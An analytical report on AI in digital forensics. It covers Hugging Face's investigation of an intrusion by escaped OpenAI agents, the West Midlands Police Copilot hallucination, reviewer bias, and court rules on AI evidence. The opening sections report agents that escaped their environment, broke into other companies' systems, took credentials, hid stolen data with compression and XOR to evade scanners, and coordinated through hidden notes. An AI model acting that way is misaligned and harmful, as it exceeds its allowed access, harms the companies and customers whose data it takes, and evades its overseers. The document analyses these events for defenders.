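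Comparing the attacker's log with Hugging Face's logs protects against this, but only for events that involved Hugging Face's systems. According to daily counts reported by noze, 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. Many of those actions took place on other companies' machines, and Hugging Face's logs could confirm far less about them, so the account of those two days depends more heavily on the attacker's log.

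### Hours instead of days

The claim that agents did days of work in hours is plausible. A person who spent ten seconds reading each of the 17,613 actions would need about 49 hours, or six working days, before any decoding or cross-checking.

But this is the company's estimate, since nobody timed a human team on the same logs. It also seems to cover only the first analysis. Hugging Face published the detailed timeline two weeks after it cut off the attacker, and was still correcting it on July 30. Some of that time must have gone into writing the timeline and removing sensitive details, so the delay doesn't refute the claim, but a company may need much longer than "hours" to produce an account fit to publish.

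*Shiny, Sharp Objects*, a sceptical commentary, argues that the disclosure shows AI defence is still immature. The missed escalation supports that view, while the work on the attacker's encoded data is the best evidence against it.

### Secrets that the first scan missed

The team needed to know which passwords, keys, access tokens and other secrets the attacker had taken. A scanner finds secrets by looking for recognisable text, like the fixed prefix of many access tokens. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the secrets, and decoding the data recovered four times as many.

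The attacking agents had compressed their data, split it into chunks and scrambled it with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the key is 00101010, the letter "A", stored as 01000001, becomes 01101011, which is the letter "k". Applying the same key again turns "k" back into "A". Anyone with the key can recover the data exactly, but a scanner without it finds no recognisable text.

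The attacking agents had leaked the key in the logs. ZenML reports that GLM 5.2 helped the team work out both the key and the encoding. The task suited a model well because wrong guesses are easy to detect. The right key produces data that decompresses into readable text, which a wrong key almost never does.

The first scan found 25% of the secrets that the team eventually identified. Hugging Face deciphered "most" of the encoded data, and the rest may contain more secrets, so the first scan probably found no more than 25% of all the secrets the attacker took. The share that the final search found is unknown.

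If the company had replaced only the credentials from the first scan, three-quarters of the secrets it later found would have remained usable. ZenML reports that the company instead replaced credentials even for groups of servers the attacker hadn't directly accessed, and rebuilt its compromised core systems from scratch. These measures take more work, but they are effective even if the agents' list is incomplete. The post-mortem's co-author at the SANS Institute also prefers rebuilding from clean copies to relying on a reconstructed attack path.

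### What Hugging Face corrected

The company's account changed considerably between the July 16 disclosure and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline of July 27:

| Subject | July 16 | July 27, with later edits |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The "full attacker action log" | "Some of the agent logs" |
| Actions | "Tens of thousands", of which more than 17,000 were in the log | About 17,600 recovered |
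| First way in | A dataset loader that ran remote code | A dataset file that exposed local files without running code |
| Customer data | Still under review | Five customer datasets accessed, plus some search records |
| Company software | Published software verified clean | The attacker could change source code, but the company found no unauthorised change |
| Attacker | Unknown model | OpenAI's models |

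Some of these changes add information that the company didn't have on July 16. The change from the "full" log to "some" of the logs is more important, because a reader of the first version could reasonably have assumed that nothing was missing. The description of the first entry point also matters in practice, because a company that only stopped its loader from running remote code would still have been exposed to the trick with local files.

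Hugging Face made further corrections after July 27. It clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the attacker was inside its systems for about two and a half of them. On July 30, it also softened its description of the five customer datasets. noze's summary still describes the datasets as holding solutions to the exercises, but the corrected timeline states only that their names and files suggest a connection. The datasets may hold solutions, but their file names don't establish that.

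The name of the code-testing service that the agents took over also caused confusion. It was labeled "CyberGym", the name of another set of hacking exercises. According to the July 30 correction, an unknown third party had set up the service and given it that label. The models in the AuditBench test also relied too much on names, but these corrections don't show whether an agent or a person made the original mistakes at Hugging Face.

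### What outsiders could confirm

The best outside check on Hugging Face's investigation happened by accident. OpenAI investigated its agents' behaviour separately, found credentials that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them after finding them in its own investigation. Hugging Face's investigation therefore passed a small test of recall on items that Hugging Face hadn't chosen.

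Evidence from ordinary software also supported some of the reassuring findings. The company's published packages matched their expected digests, and its network records showed no bulk copying of an internal database. The network finding covers only the machines the company examined and doesn't rule out the theft of a small amount of data.

By the end of August, four accounts had been published. Three came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the package server. The fourth, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was written by two staff members of the AI-testing organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research. The trade site breached.company says the four accounts corroborate each other on the forensics. That is good evidence for the main events, but three of the four come from companies involved in the incident. The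 METR investigation examined how the agents reasoned and worked together, not whether Hugging Face had interpreted each command correctly.

The accounts also aren't fully independent. OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21, and Hugging Face's timeline, published six days later, cites OpenAI's explanation of how the agents escaped. When the two companies agree about the escape or the agents' motive, one may be repeating the other.

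The later reports included details that Hugging Face's evidence could hardly have shown. Hugging Face wrote about "the agent", but METR describes several agents coordinating through a shared message board. OpenAI identifies two models and attributes most of the activity to an unreleased one. Willison writes that agents had begun leaving each other notes on the package server in May, two months before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face's logs didn't contain those notes, so a better investigating model wouldn't have found them.

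Neither noze nor ZenML reports how often GLM 5.2 misread an action. OpenAI could help measure this if it kept complete records of its agents' commands. An outside examiner could compare a random sample of Hugging Face's clusters with those records to estimate precision, then draw a second sample from OpenAI's records to see how many actions Hugging Face missed.

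## Mistakes that human reviewers miss

Hugging Face could correct its account partly because other organisations held their own records of the same attack. Only one person, a colleague or manager, checks most investigation reports before acting on them. Whether that person catches a mistake depends on the kind of mistake and on how much of the evidence they open.

In autumn 2025, a British police force gave a safety committee an intelligence report describing a football match that Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented. The error had gone unnoticed in an email, a plan and a commanders' meeting over the previous seven weeks, though looking up one old football result would have exposed it.

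### Five kinds of error

This table ranks five errors from easiest to hardest to notice, judged by the work a reviewer would have to do:

| Error | Example from Dana's case | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented item | The report lists a second scheduled task that isn't on the laptop | Look for the item |
| True item, wrong source | The 02:14 sign-in is real, but the report cites the mail log for it | Open the cited record |
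| Real item, misread | The report counts a blocked sign-in as a successful one | Open the record and know how to read it |
| False claim of a complete search | The report claims the agent searched all the mail logs, but one export is missing | Compare a list of all the logs with the agent's tool calls |
| Omission | The report leaves out the director's forwarding rule | Search the evidence again |

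An invented item reads like a real one, so it is easy to catch only if someone looks for it. Software can do this check when the item should be in the case files, but the check is harder to automate when the item is something in the outside world, such as a football match.

Reviewers can easily overlook a wrong source when they already know the fact is true. The mistake matters later, when someone disputes the fact and the cited record does not contain it. A misread record takes more skill to catch, because the reviewer has to know, for example, which code in a sign-in log means the system refused the password.

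A false claim of a complete search does extra harm because it discourages anyone from searching again. But a reviewer can disprove it without finding what the agent missed, by pointing to one log that the agent's tool calls never opened. An omission is harder to catch because the report contains no statement to check. For example, most agents missed a login script on a hacked server, and a person reading their reports would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

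### The West Ham match

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa hosted the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October, the city's safety advisory group had decided to bar the visiting fans, on a recommendation from West Midlands Police. The group brings together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at events.

After public criticism of the ban, the group's chair asked the police for a written report to consider at another meeting on 24 October. In the report, the police said that Maccabi's most recent UK match was against the London club West Ham on 9 November 2023. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, later told MPs that the two clubs had never played each other. According to Parliament's transcript of the hearing, he said West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, and that Maccabi's last match in Britain was against Chelsea.

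In a letter to MPs, the force's chief constable gave the dates on which the error moved through the force (Guildford, 2026). The "silver" commander in the table planned the policing of the match, and the "gold" commander set the overall strategy.

| Date | What happened | Check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | An intelligence manager asked Copilot when Maccabi had last played in the UK | Look up West Ham's result for 9 November 2023 |
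| 5 September | The manager emailed the answer to the silver commander, who noted it in his plan | Ask for the original source |
| 17 September | The manager briefed the first gold meeting on it | Ask London's Metropolitan Police about the match |
| 23 October | The silver commander's written report included it | Have someone outside the planning team verify each claim |
| 24 October | The safety group considered the report | Ask the police which claims they had verified |

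The police also had a clue that they didn't need to find a more recent match. A football officer had searched the national system that forces use to share match reports and found nothing on Maccabi. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the national lead for football policing explained that Maccabi had played in Britain but that the system held no recorded incidents. One MP replied, "Is that not your answer?" The officer searched Google instead, and the intelligence manager separately used Copilot.

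Once the match was in the plan, the obvious check was to ask the Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved in London, which any force preparing for them would want to know. When an MP asked why nobody had done this, Guildford replied that the item was wrong and irrelevant. Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, told the Commons that a phone call would quickly have shown that the match never happened (Hansard, 2026).

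In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, also found that some material in the force's report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure. The commander responsible for intelligence on the match took no part in preparing the report. That commander might have caught the error, but a review by intelligence staff would not have been fully independent, because an intelligence manager had run the Copilot search.

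The safety group could also have caught the mistake. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that the group didn't challenge the police enough. Members could reasonably expect the police to have checked their own intelligence, but anyone at the meeting could have looked up the match.

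A written policy on AI didn't lead anyone to verify Copilot's answer either. On 17 September, the day of the gold meeting, an independent ethics panel asked the force how it would handle access to Copilot and whether it would train staff. The JC reports that an assistant chief constable replied that a policy on permitted uses already existed. Bradley, however, told the Commons that the force had not yet authorised the use of AI, and it is unclear which description is more accurate.

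### What the police told MPs

By the first hearing, on 1 December 2025, the force had reviewed the report and knew the match was false. Guildford attributed the error to "social media scraping". When an MP suggested that it came from an AI search, Guildford answered, "No, not at all." On 6 January 2026, he told the committee, "We do not use AI," and blamed a Google search.

The Home Affairs Committee found that people within the force had by then disclosed the use of Copilot, but nobody had told Guildford. He learned of it on 9 January, 126 days after the search, and wrote to correct his evidence three days later. The committee accepted that he hadn't misled it intentionally, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

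The force had therefore found the false item but twice named the wrong source for it. Cooke's inspectors found the right source by interviewing the people involved. One interviewee said that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". A saved copy of the search, attached to the original email, would have shown the source on the first day.

Guildford retired in January. In August, the police watchdog notified him, three officers and a staff member that it was investigating their conduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and didn't act to keep it out of briefings, according to IOPC (2026). The notices don't mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

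### How much the invented match mattered

The safety group decided on the ban eight days before it considered the report that included the invented West Ham match. Cooke watched recordings of the two earlier police briefings and found that the one on 16 October didn't include the inaccuracies later added to the report. So the match can't have been a reason the group imposed the ban, although it may have influenced the commanders who recommended it. The match was also part of the case for keeping the ban at the meeting on 24 October, which the chair described as a completely fresh consideration.

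The passage that Lord Mann read to MPs didn't mention any trouble at the West Ham match, but later accounts have made it sound more incriminating. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), an article about the need to verify AI output, says Copilot referred to disorder at an earlier match between Maccabi and Aston Villa. That gets both the opponent and the content wrong.

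False claims about a match in Amsterdam in November 2024 mattered more. The police had planned to admit Maccabi's fans until 1 October, when one of their officers spoke to Dutch commanders about violence around that match. Of the eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists in the written report, seven concern Amsterdam. Five of them show how far the report departed from the evidence:

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
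|---|---|
| 5,000 officers deployed | Dutch police gave the number as 1,200 and said 5,000 referred to a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| Serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
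| Several police officers injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The river claim reverses the attacker and the victim. A reader who checked only whether the sources mentioned someone being thrown into water would have missed the error.

The committee saw confidential evidence that some key statements about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of this AI-generated information was in a letter that the gold commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The West Ham match did not reach the chair before the decision.

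The committee doesn't identify which claims came from Copilot, and it may no longer be possible to trace them all. The police said much of their account came from the call with the Dutch commanders. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer on it took handwritten notes, turned them into an email eight days later and didn't keep the originals. Some mistakes clearly involved people, such as the figure of 5,000 officers, which Guildford described as a "professional assumption" by the silver commander.

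### Confirmation bias and the AI error

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits existing beliefs. Cooke concluded that it affected how the force chose its preferred option and how strongly it argued for the ban. The Home Affairs Committee agreed and added that the force had selected evidence partly to justify the ban. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism influenced the recommendation.

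Copilot produced a false statement, while the bias affected how people treated the statements they had. At the January hearing, the committee's chair suggested that officers had searched for reasons to ban the fans. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara objected that the Copilot search took place while the force was still planning to admit them. The dates support him, since the search came 26 days before the call with the Dutch police. A wish to justify the ban therefore doesn't explain why the intelligence manager asked Copilot the question.

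The bias better explains why officers did not catch the AI error. By October, the force believed that Maccabi's fans were unusually dangerous. A peaceful recent match in London would have counted against that belief, but officers were looking mainly for evidence of danger and did not check how the match had gone. Checking would have shown them that there was no match.

Copilot probably strengthened the bias in turn. Its statements about Amsterdam seemed to support what the force already thought, and officers repeated them in writing. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* draws on work by the psychologist Itiel Dror to describe how small biases early in an investigation can "snowball" as later examiners build on them. It therefore recommends blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion.

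People, not Copilot, made the most serious omission. In early September, the force received high-confidence intelligence that some local people intended to "arm themselves" against Maccabi's fans. Bradley told the Commons that the police didn't pass this on to the safety group. Its members would not have learned of the threat even if they had checked every sentence in the report.

The force also consulted only the Dutch police about the fans, although Maccabi had since played in other European countries. It has now barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026). The ban should prevent another invented match, but it won't make officers look for evidence against their own view.

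### Experiments on human judgement

Reviewers also tend to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, volunteers compared a culprit's face with three candidates that a computer had supposedly selected. Each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score. Volunteers tended to judge the candidate with the highest score to look most like the culprit.

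Professionals are also open to influence. The same paper describes an earlier study in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. The researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, and the examiners changed 17% of their judgements. In another study, DNA analysts interpreted the same mixed sample differently if they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

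A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. This shows that the bias is widespread, but not how often it changes the outcome of a real case.

Background information about a case can also influence what digital forensic examiners find. In 2021, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror published an experiment in which 53 examiners analysed the same evidence file. Some were given information suggesting that the suspect was guilty, some were given information suggesting that she was innocent, and a control group was given neither. The examiners led to expect innocence recorded the fewest traces. Even examiners given the same background information often disagreed about what was in the file and what it meant.

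That result gives a more realistic human baseline for judging agents. An agent that misses traces may still do as well as some examiners, and a reviewer who disagrees with an agent isn't necessarily right. Reviewers who read an agent's report before opening the evidence also start with a supposed account of what happened, much as the examiners did with the background information. If the report begins "the intruder entered through a phishing email", the reviewer may be less likely to notice signs of another way in.

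Asking the model to explain its answer does little to help reviewers catch mistakes, because the explanation can be false even when the answer is right, as in the photograph tests. Even if an explanation is convincing, reviewers still have to open the records it mentions.

### What a reviewer needs

Many organisations respond to these risks by requiring a person to approve the output before anyone acts on it. The West Ham match got past several people, so approval alone is weak protection. Police Professional argues that reading an output and finding it reasonable doesn't provide the same safeguard as checking it against the underlying evidence.

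An agent can produce claims much faster than a person can verify them. Das and colleagues split their models' phone reports into 612 claims. At three minutes each, one person would need about 31 hours to check them all. If a manager allows two hours, the reviewer will have to skip most of the claims, so it is better to choose in advance which ones to check.

The reviewer also needs the original evidence. A careful reader who has only the finished report can notice contradictions but can't tell whether the agent misread a log. The reviewer should have the logs or disk image, the recorded tool calls and their output, and a list of the sources the agent didn't open, which can help identify possible omissions.

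Several reviewers are little better than one if each assumes that someone else has done the checking. Reviewers may also defer to rank. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes how a fingerprint examiner may hesitate to contradict a respected senior colleague. The Birmingham safety group faced similar pressure. Cooke noted that the police sent unusually many representatives to its meetings, and unusually senior ones, who argued so emphatically that members had little option but to accept the ban. A reviewer needs enough authority to stop a report as well as the skill to find its errors.

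Controlling what reviewers see first can help protect their judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, in which experts examine the evidence itself before they receive other relevant information, starting with whatever is most objective and least likely to bias them. For example, a handwriting expert studies the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

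In Dana's case, the reviewer could read the sign-in and mail logs for that night and write down what seemed suspicious before opening the agent's report. They might then find the director's forwarding rule even if the agent left it out. This takes much more work than reading the report first, because the reviewer repeats part of the investigation. A firm could do it only for findings that would lead the firm to accuse someone or declare the intruder gone, and check a sample of the rest.

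Reviewers should also record which evidence they opened. Cooke's inspectors received no evidence that West Midlands officers made notes at the time on several key documents. Without such notes, a later investigator can see that an officer approved a report but not whether the officer checked anything in it.

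## What courts and forensic standards require

A reviewer's notes matter more if a case goes to court, where someone with a strong reason to disagree will read them. Suppose the police charge a man with the intrusion in Dana's case. The prosecution relies on one finding from the agent's report, that whoever entered the director's account at 02:31 created a rule forwarding messages about invoices to an outside address.

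The court has to decide whether the mail log is really the firm's, whether the agent's method was reliable, and whether the defendant's lawyers can test the finding. US federal courts have established rules for findings presented by a human expert but no clear rule for those presented without one, and an attempt to write such a rule stalled in 2026.

### Is the log genuine?

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the prosecution needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the prosecution claims. The firm's technician could testify about exporting it. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person could instead certify in writing that the copy's hash value matches the original's.

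Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system, such as an X-ray machine, by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 901's low threshold still applies to this showing.

Authenticity alone therefore does little to show that a finding is true. An agent can misread a genuine log, and its report is still authentic even if every finding in it is false.

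### Is the method reliable?

Rule 702 sets a higher standard for experts. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and is the product of reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. A forensic examiner who used the agent and testified about the forwarding rule would have to defend that use under Rule 702.

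Judges assess reliability with factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A judge doesn't have to apply every factor.

An agent's error rate is hard to state because the relevant rate depends on the finding. The court needs to know how often the agent reports things that aren't there when the claim is that a forwarding rule exists, and how often it misses things when the claim is that the intruder entered no other accounts. Mulder's NIST case gives a figure for false reports and the Cyber Defense Benchmark gives one for misses, but neither test used a small firm's mail log, so a defence lawyer could fairly object to both figures.

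The firm could measure the rate itself, but it would need many test cases. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the highest error rate *p* that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Sixty perfect tests leave open an error rate of up to about 5%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300. The result would also apply only to that model with that harness, and it might not last, since Kassianik and colleagues saw scores drop within weeks.

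### Can the other side test it?

A lawyer can ask a human examiner under oath why they ignored a record or what would have changed their mind. A model given the same questions generates a new answer, which may not describe how it reached the original finding. The defence therefore needs the mail log and the agent's instructions and recorded tool calls, so that a defence examiner can look for mistakes.

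This works well for the forwarding rule. The defence examiner can open the cited row of the log and check whether the rule is there. The agent's reliability then hardly matters, because the prosecution can present the row itself through a witness who understands mail logs.

No single row of data can confirm that no other accounts were entered. That claim depends on the whole search, so to check it the defence would have to examine every query or repeat the search.

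### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

A party can avoid calling an expert by presenting a model's output through someone who merely ran the software. As an extreme example, Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (abstract reprinted in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

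The federal judiciary's evidence committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Public comment ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026.

The comments were divided. In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted 59 by the deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee then rewrote the draft:

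| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness giving it | The same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
| Standard | Rule 702(a)–(d), by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers | Facts that a court can accept without proof |
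| Expert to establish reliability | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required, with exceptions |
| Advance notice to the other side | Discussed only in the accompanying note | Required |

Under either version, the prosecution would have to show that the agent's method was reliable. It couldn't get the agent's finding admitted just by having the technician read it aloud.

The revised draft's note suggests that a judge examine, among other things, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. An agent with complete tool-call records would do fairly well on auditing but, at present, badly on validation.

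Another problem is that nobody can fully explain how language models reach an answer. The note advises judges to exclude unexplained output in most cases, but it lets a party overcome the objection by having an expert describe the system's training and show a low error rate. Admission would therefore depend mostly on test results, which is a reason to test agents on realistic cases long before a trial.

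Rule 707 would also have made Rule 901(b)(9) largely irrelevant to AI output. Rule 707's reliability standard is stricter, so evidence that met it would also satisfy the accuracy requirement in 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes a committee memo that gives electric scales and blood pressure machines as examples of devices outside Rule 707.

### Who objected, and why

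The Justice Department told the committee in May 2026 that it would prefer no Rule 707. It considers the problem hypothetical and thinks judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. It also worries that the rule would cover familiar technologies that combine AI with other software.

Federal public defenders disagreed. Nicole Owens, who spoke for them, said they were already seeing such evidence in their cases. She used Cellebrite, a program for extracting data from phones, to show where the rule should apply. A straight copy of a phone may need no expert, she said, but if someone feeds the data into an AI tool to infer relationships, the tool's conclusions need the same scrutiny as an expert's opinion.

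That distinction suits investigative agents. Exporting the mail log is copying, while deciding that the intruder created the forwarding rule is drawing a conclusion. An agent may do both in one run, so the records have to show which steps copied data and which drew conclusions.

Defence lawyers see more of the evidence offered against their clients than the public does, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem was already occurring. Still, a count of such cases would be more useful than either side's impression.

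Trial lawyers mostly objected to the rule's breadth. Their association, the American Association for Justice, argued that the published draft could impose expert standards on geolocation data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Changing "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" addresses much of this objection, but the new definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That could still include much ordinary software.

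Cost was another objection. Proskauer reports a concern that expensive technical experts would create an "uneven playing field". The expense could hurt defendants too, since one who used an agent to search the prosecution's logs might have to hire an expert before presenting what the agent found.

Others feared that Rule 707 would invite parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised on the draft, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is persuasive as to the published draft, because it added a requirement without removing any existing ones.

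Borrowing Rule 702's requirements was also disputed. A hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) includes testimony that these requirements use "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and fit machines poorly. The committee kept them because experts also rely on AI. With separate standards, the same output could face a different test depending on whether an expert presented it.

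### What happened in autumn 2026

According to Proskauer, the Standing Committee, which oversees the evidence committee, sent the rule back in June 2026. The evidence committee had already decided in May not to seek another round of comment until technical experts and practising lawyers had examined the revised draft at a symposium in October.

Before the symposium, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), an organisation of corporate and defence lawyers, asked how anyone can test AI evidence at trial if no expert is available for cross-examination (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). The revised draft leaves this problem open, because an expert might satisfy the judge before trial and the jury might then see only the output. The committee's note suggests warning jurors that machines make errors, which is a weak substitute for questioning an expert.

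The autumn discussions brought the project closer to being shelved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it because of the burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. That is not a formal decision to abandon it. Even a draft published in summer 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028, so one published in 2027 would probably take effect in December 2029.

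Bellin proposes applying the hearsay rule, which usually stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them, to AI statements. The committee had thought the rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and a machine can't be cross-examined. Bellin replies that hearsay law also has well-developed exceptions for admitting trustworthy statements. One of these, Rule 807, requires a statement to be more useful than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. For the forwarding rule, the log row would be better evidence than the agent's description of it, so the prosecution would have to present the row, which seems right.

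The symposium also discussed fabricated evidence. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who claims a recording is an AI fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. At present, a court can admit a video because a witness recognises the people in it, although a person can easily recognise someone in a fake.

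Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. More may encounter one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Meta have warned US courts about the difficulty of spotting deepfakes. An investigator who saves an online video with a digest can prove that the copy hasn't changed since then, but the video may already have been fake.

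### Experts who relied on language models

Judges are applying existing rules to experts who used chatbots. In January 2025, a federal court in Minnesota excluded a Stanford professor's declaration on the dangers of AI-generated misinformation because it contained false citations produced by GPT-4o. Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* uses the ruling to warn other experts.

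A court imposed a lighter penalty for a smaller mistake in a copyright case against Anthropic. The defence used a language model to format a citation in an expert's declaration, and the model got the details wrong, though the link still led to a real article. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the court called this "a plain and simple AI hallucination" and criticised the defence for missing it in a manual check. In May 2025, the court struck the paragraph containing the citation but kept the rest of the declaration, though it said the mistake had damaged the expert's credibility.

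Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) contrasts this with *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah case about charges billed to public health insurance. The plaintiff's expert had ChatGPT generate his report and didn't verify it. The plaintiff learned of this only when the other side questioned the expert under oath. Willkie calls the consequences of a report full of invented material "devastating".

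Using a chatbot doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) describes a New York case about an axe whose head came off. The plaintiff's expert used ChatGPT to confirm his proposed alternative design, and the court refused to exclude him. He had formed his opinion from his own experience before consulting the model, so the opinion could stand without it.

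These cases involve chatbots that helped write or check reports. An agent that searches evidence raises harder questions, but the cases suggest that courts care most about whether the expert has an independent basis for the opinion and has verified the model's output. An examiner who opened the log and found the forwarding rule would be in a much better position than one who only signed the agent's report.

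### Prompts as evidence

An expert's instructions to a model can also become evidence. In 2026, 3M defended a $61 million lawsuit over a 2020 factory explosion in Houston that killed three people. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* reports that the company's expert had asked ChatGPT for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

The plaintiffs' lawyers became suspicious when they saw a document called a "Citation Overlay", according to Irish Legal News. They requested the expert's prompts and received 350 pages of conversations. He admitted in court that ChatGPT had created most of the report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the plaintiffs put the share at over 80%.

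The prompt's wording caused much of the problem because it stated the conclusion before the analysis started. Telling an agent to "find evidence that Peter Novak entered the account" creates the same problem. Baloyi and colleagues found that models may comply with such instructions. A neutral instruction, such as "list every sign-in to the director's account and its source", is easier to defend and less likely to bias the search.

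In US criminal cases, prosecutors must also give the defence material evidence that favours the accused, under the 1963 Supreme Court decision *Brady v. Maryland*. English law similarly requires prosecutors to disclose material that might undermine their case. If the police ran an agent five times and one run pointed to a different intruder, they should keep that run and consider whether to disclose it, because saving only the runs that fit the charge would hide a possible weakness in the case.

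### Laws on AI-written police reports

Utah and California passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with AI. Utah requires such a report to carry a disclaimer and requires the author to certify that they have checked it for accuracy.

California's law, SB 524, took effect in January 2026 and goes further. An officer who uses AI to write a report must disclose this in the report, name the program, and sign to confirm having reviewed the contents. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, together with a record of who used the AI and which video or audio it drew on.

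The draft is valuable because a reader can compare it with the final report and see what the officer changed. Without it, an officer challenged on a mistake can blame the software, and nobody can check. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined Axon's report-writing product Draft One and found that it didn't save the original draft.

A label also helps only if people read it and act on it. At West Midlands Police, a disclosure rule would have helped only if the manager who ran the Copilot search had followed it. Both state laws cover law enforcement agencies, so they wouldn't apply to a report that Dana's firm commissioned.

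### England's presumption about computers

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to show that the machine had worked properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered the requirement burdensome and recommended repeal.

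The Post Office scandal exposed the weakness of the presumption that computers work correctly. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, relying on shortfalls shown by Horizon, a faulty accounting system. A defendant could challenge Horizon only with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier held the records that might have shown one.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. It suggested that reform should focus on evidence generated by software and exclude ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. Drafting Rule 707 involved the same difficulty of protecting defendants from complex software without requiring an expert for every email.

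The presumption fits language models especially poorly, because accepting that the computer was working gives a court no reason to believe an agent's finding. An agent can misread a blocked sign-in as a successful one while its software runs exactly as designed. A breath-testing machine that gives a wrong reading, by contrast, is broken, and an engineer may be able to find the fault.

### Evidence under the EU AI Act

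The EU AI Act regulates some investigative systems before their output reaches a court. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for use by or on behalf of law enforcement to evaluate the reliability of evidence when investigating or prosecuting crimes. An AI agent that police used to judge whether a log was forged would probably be high-risk.

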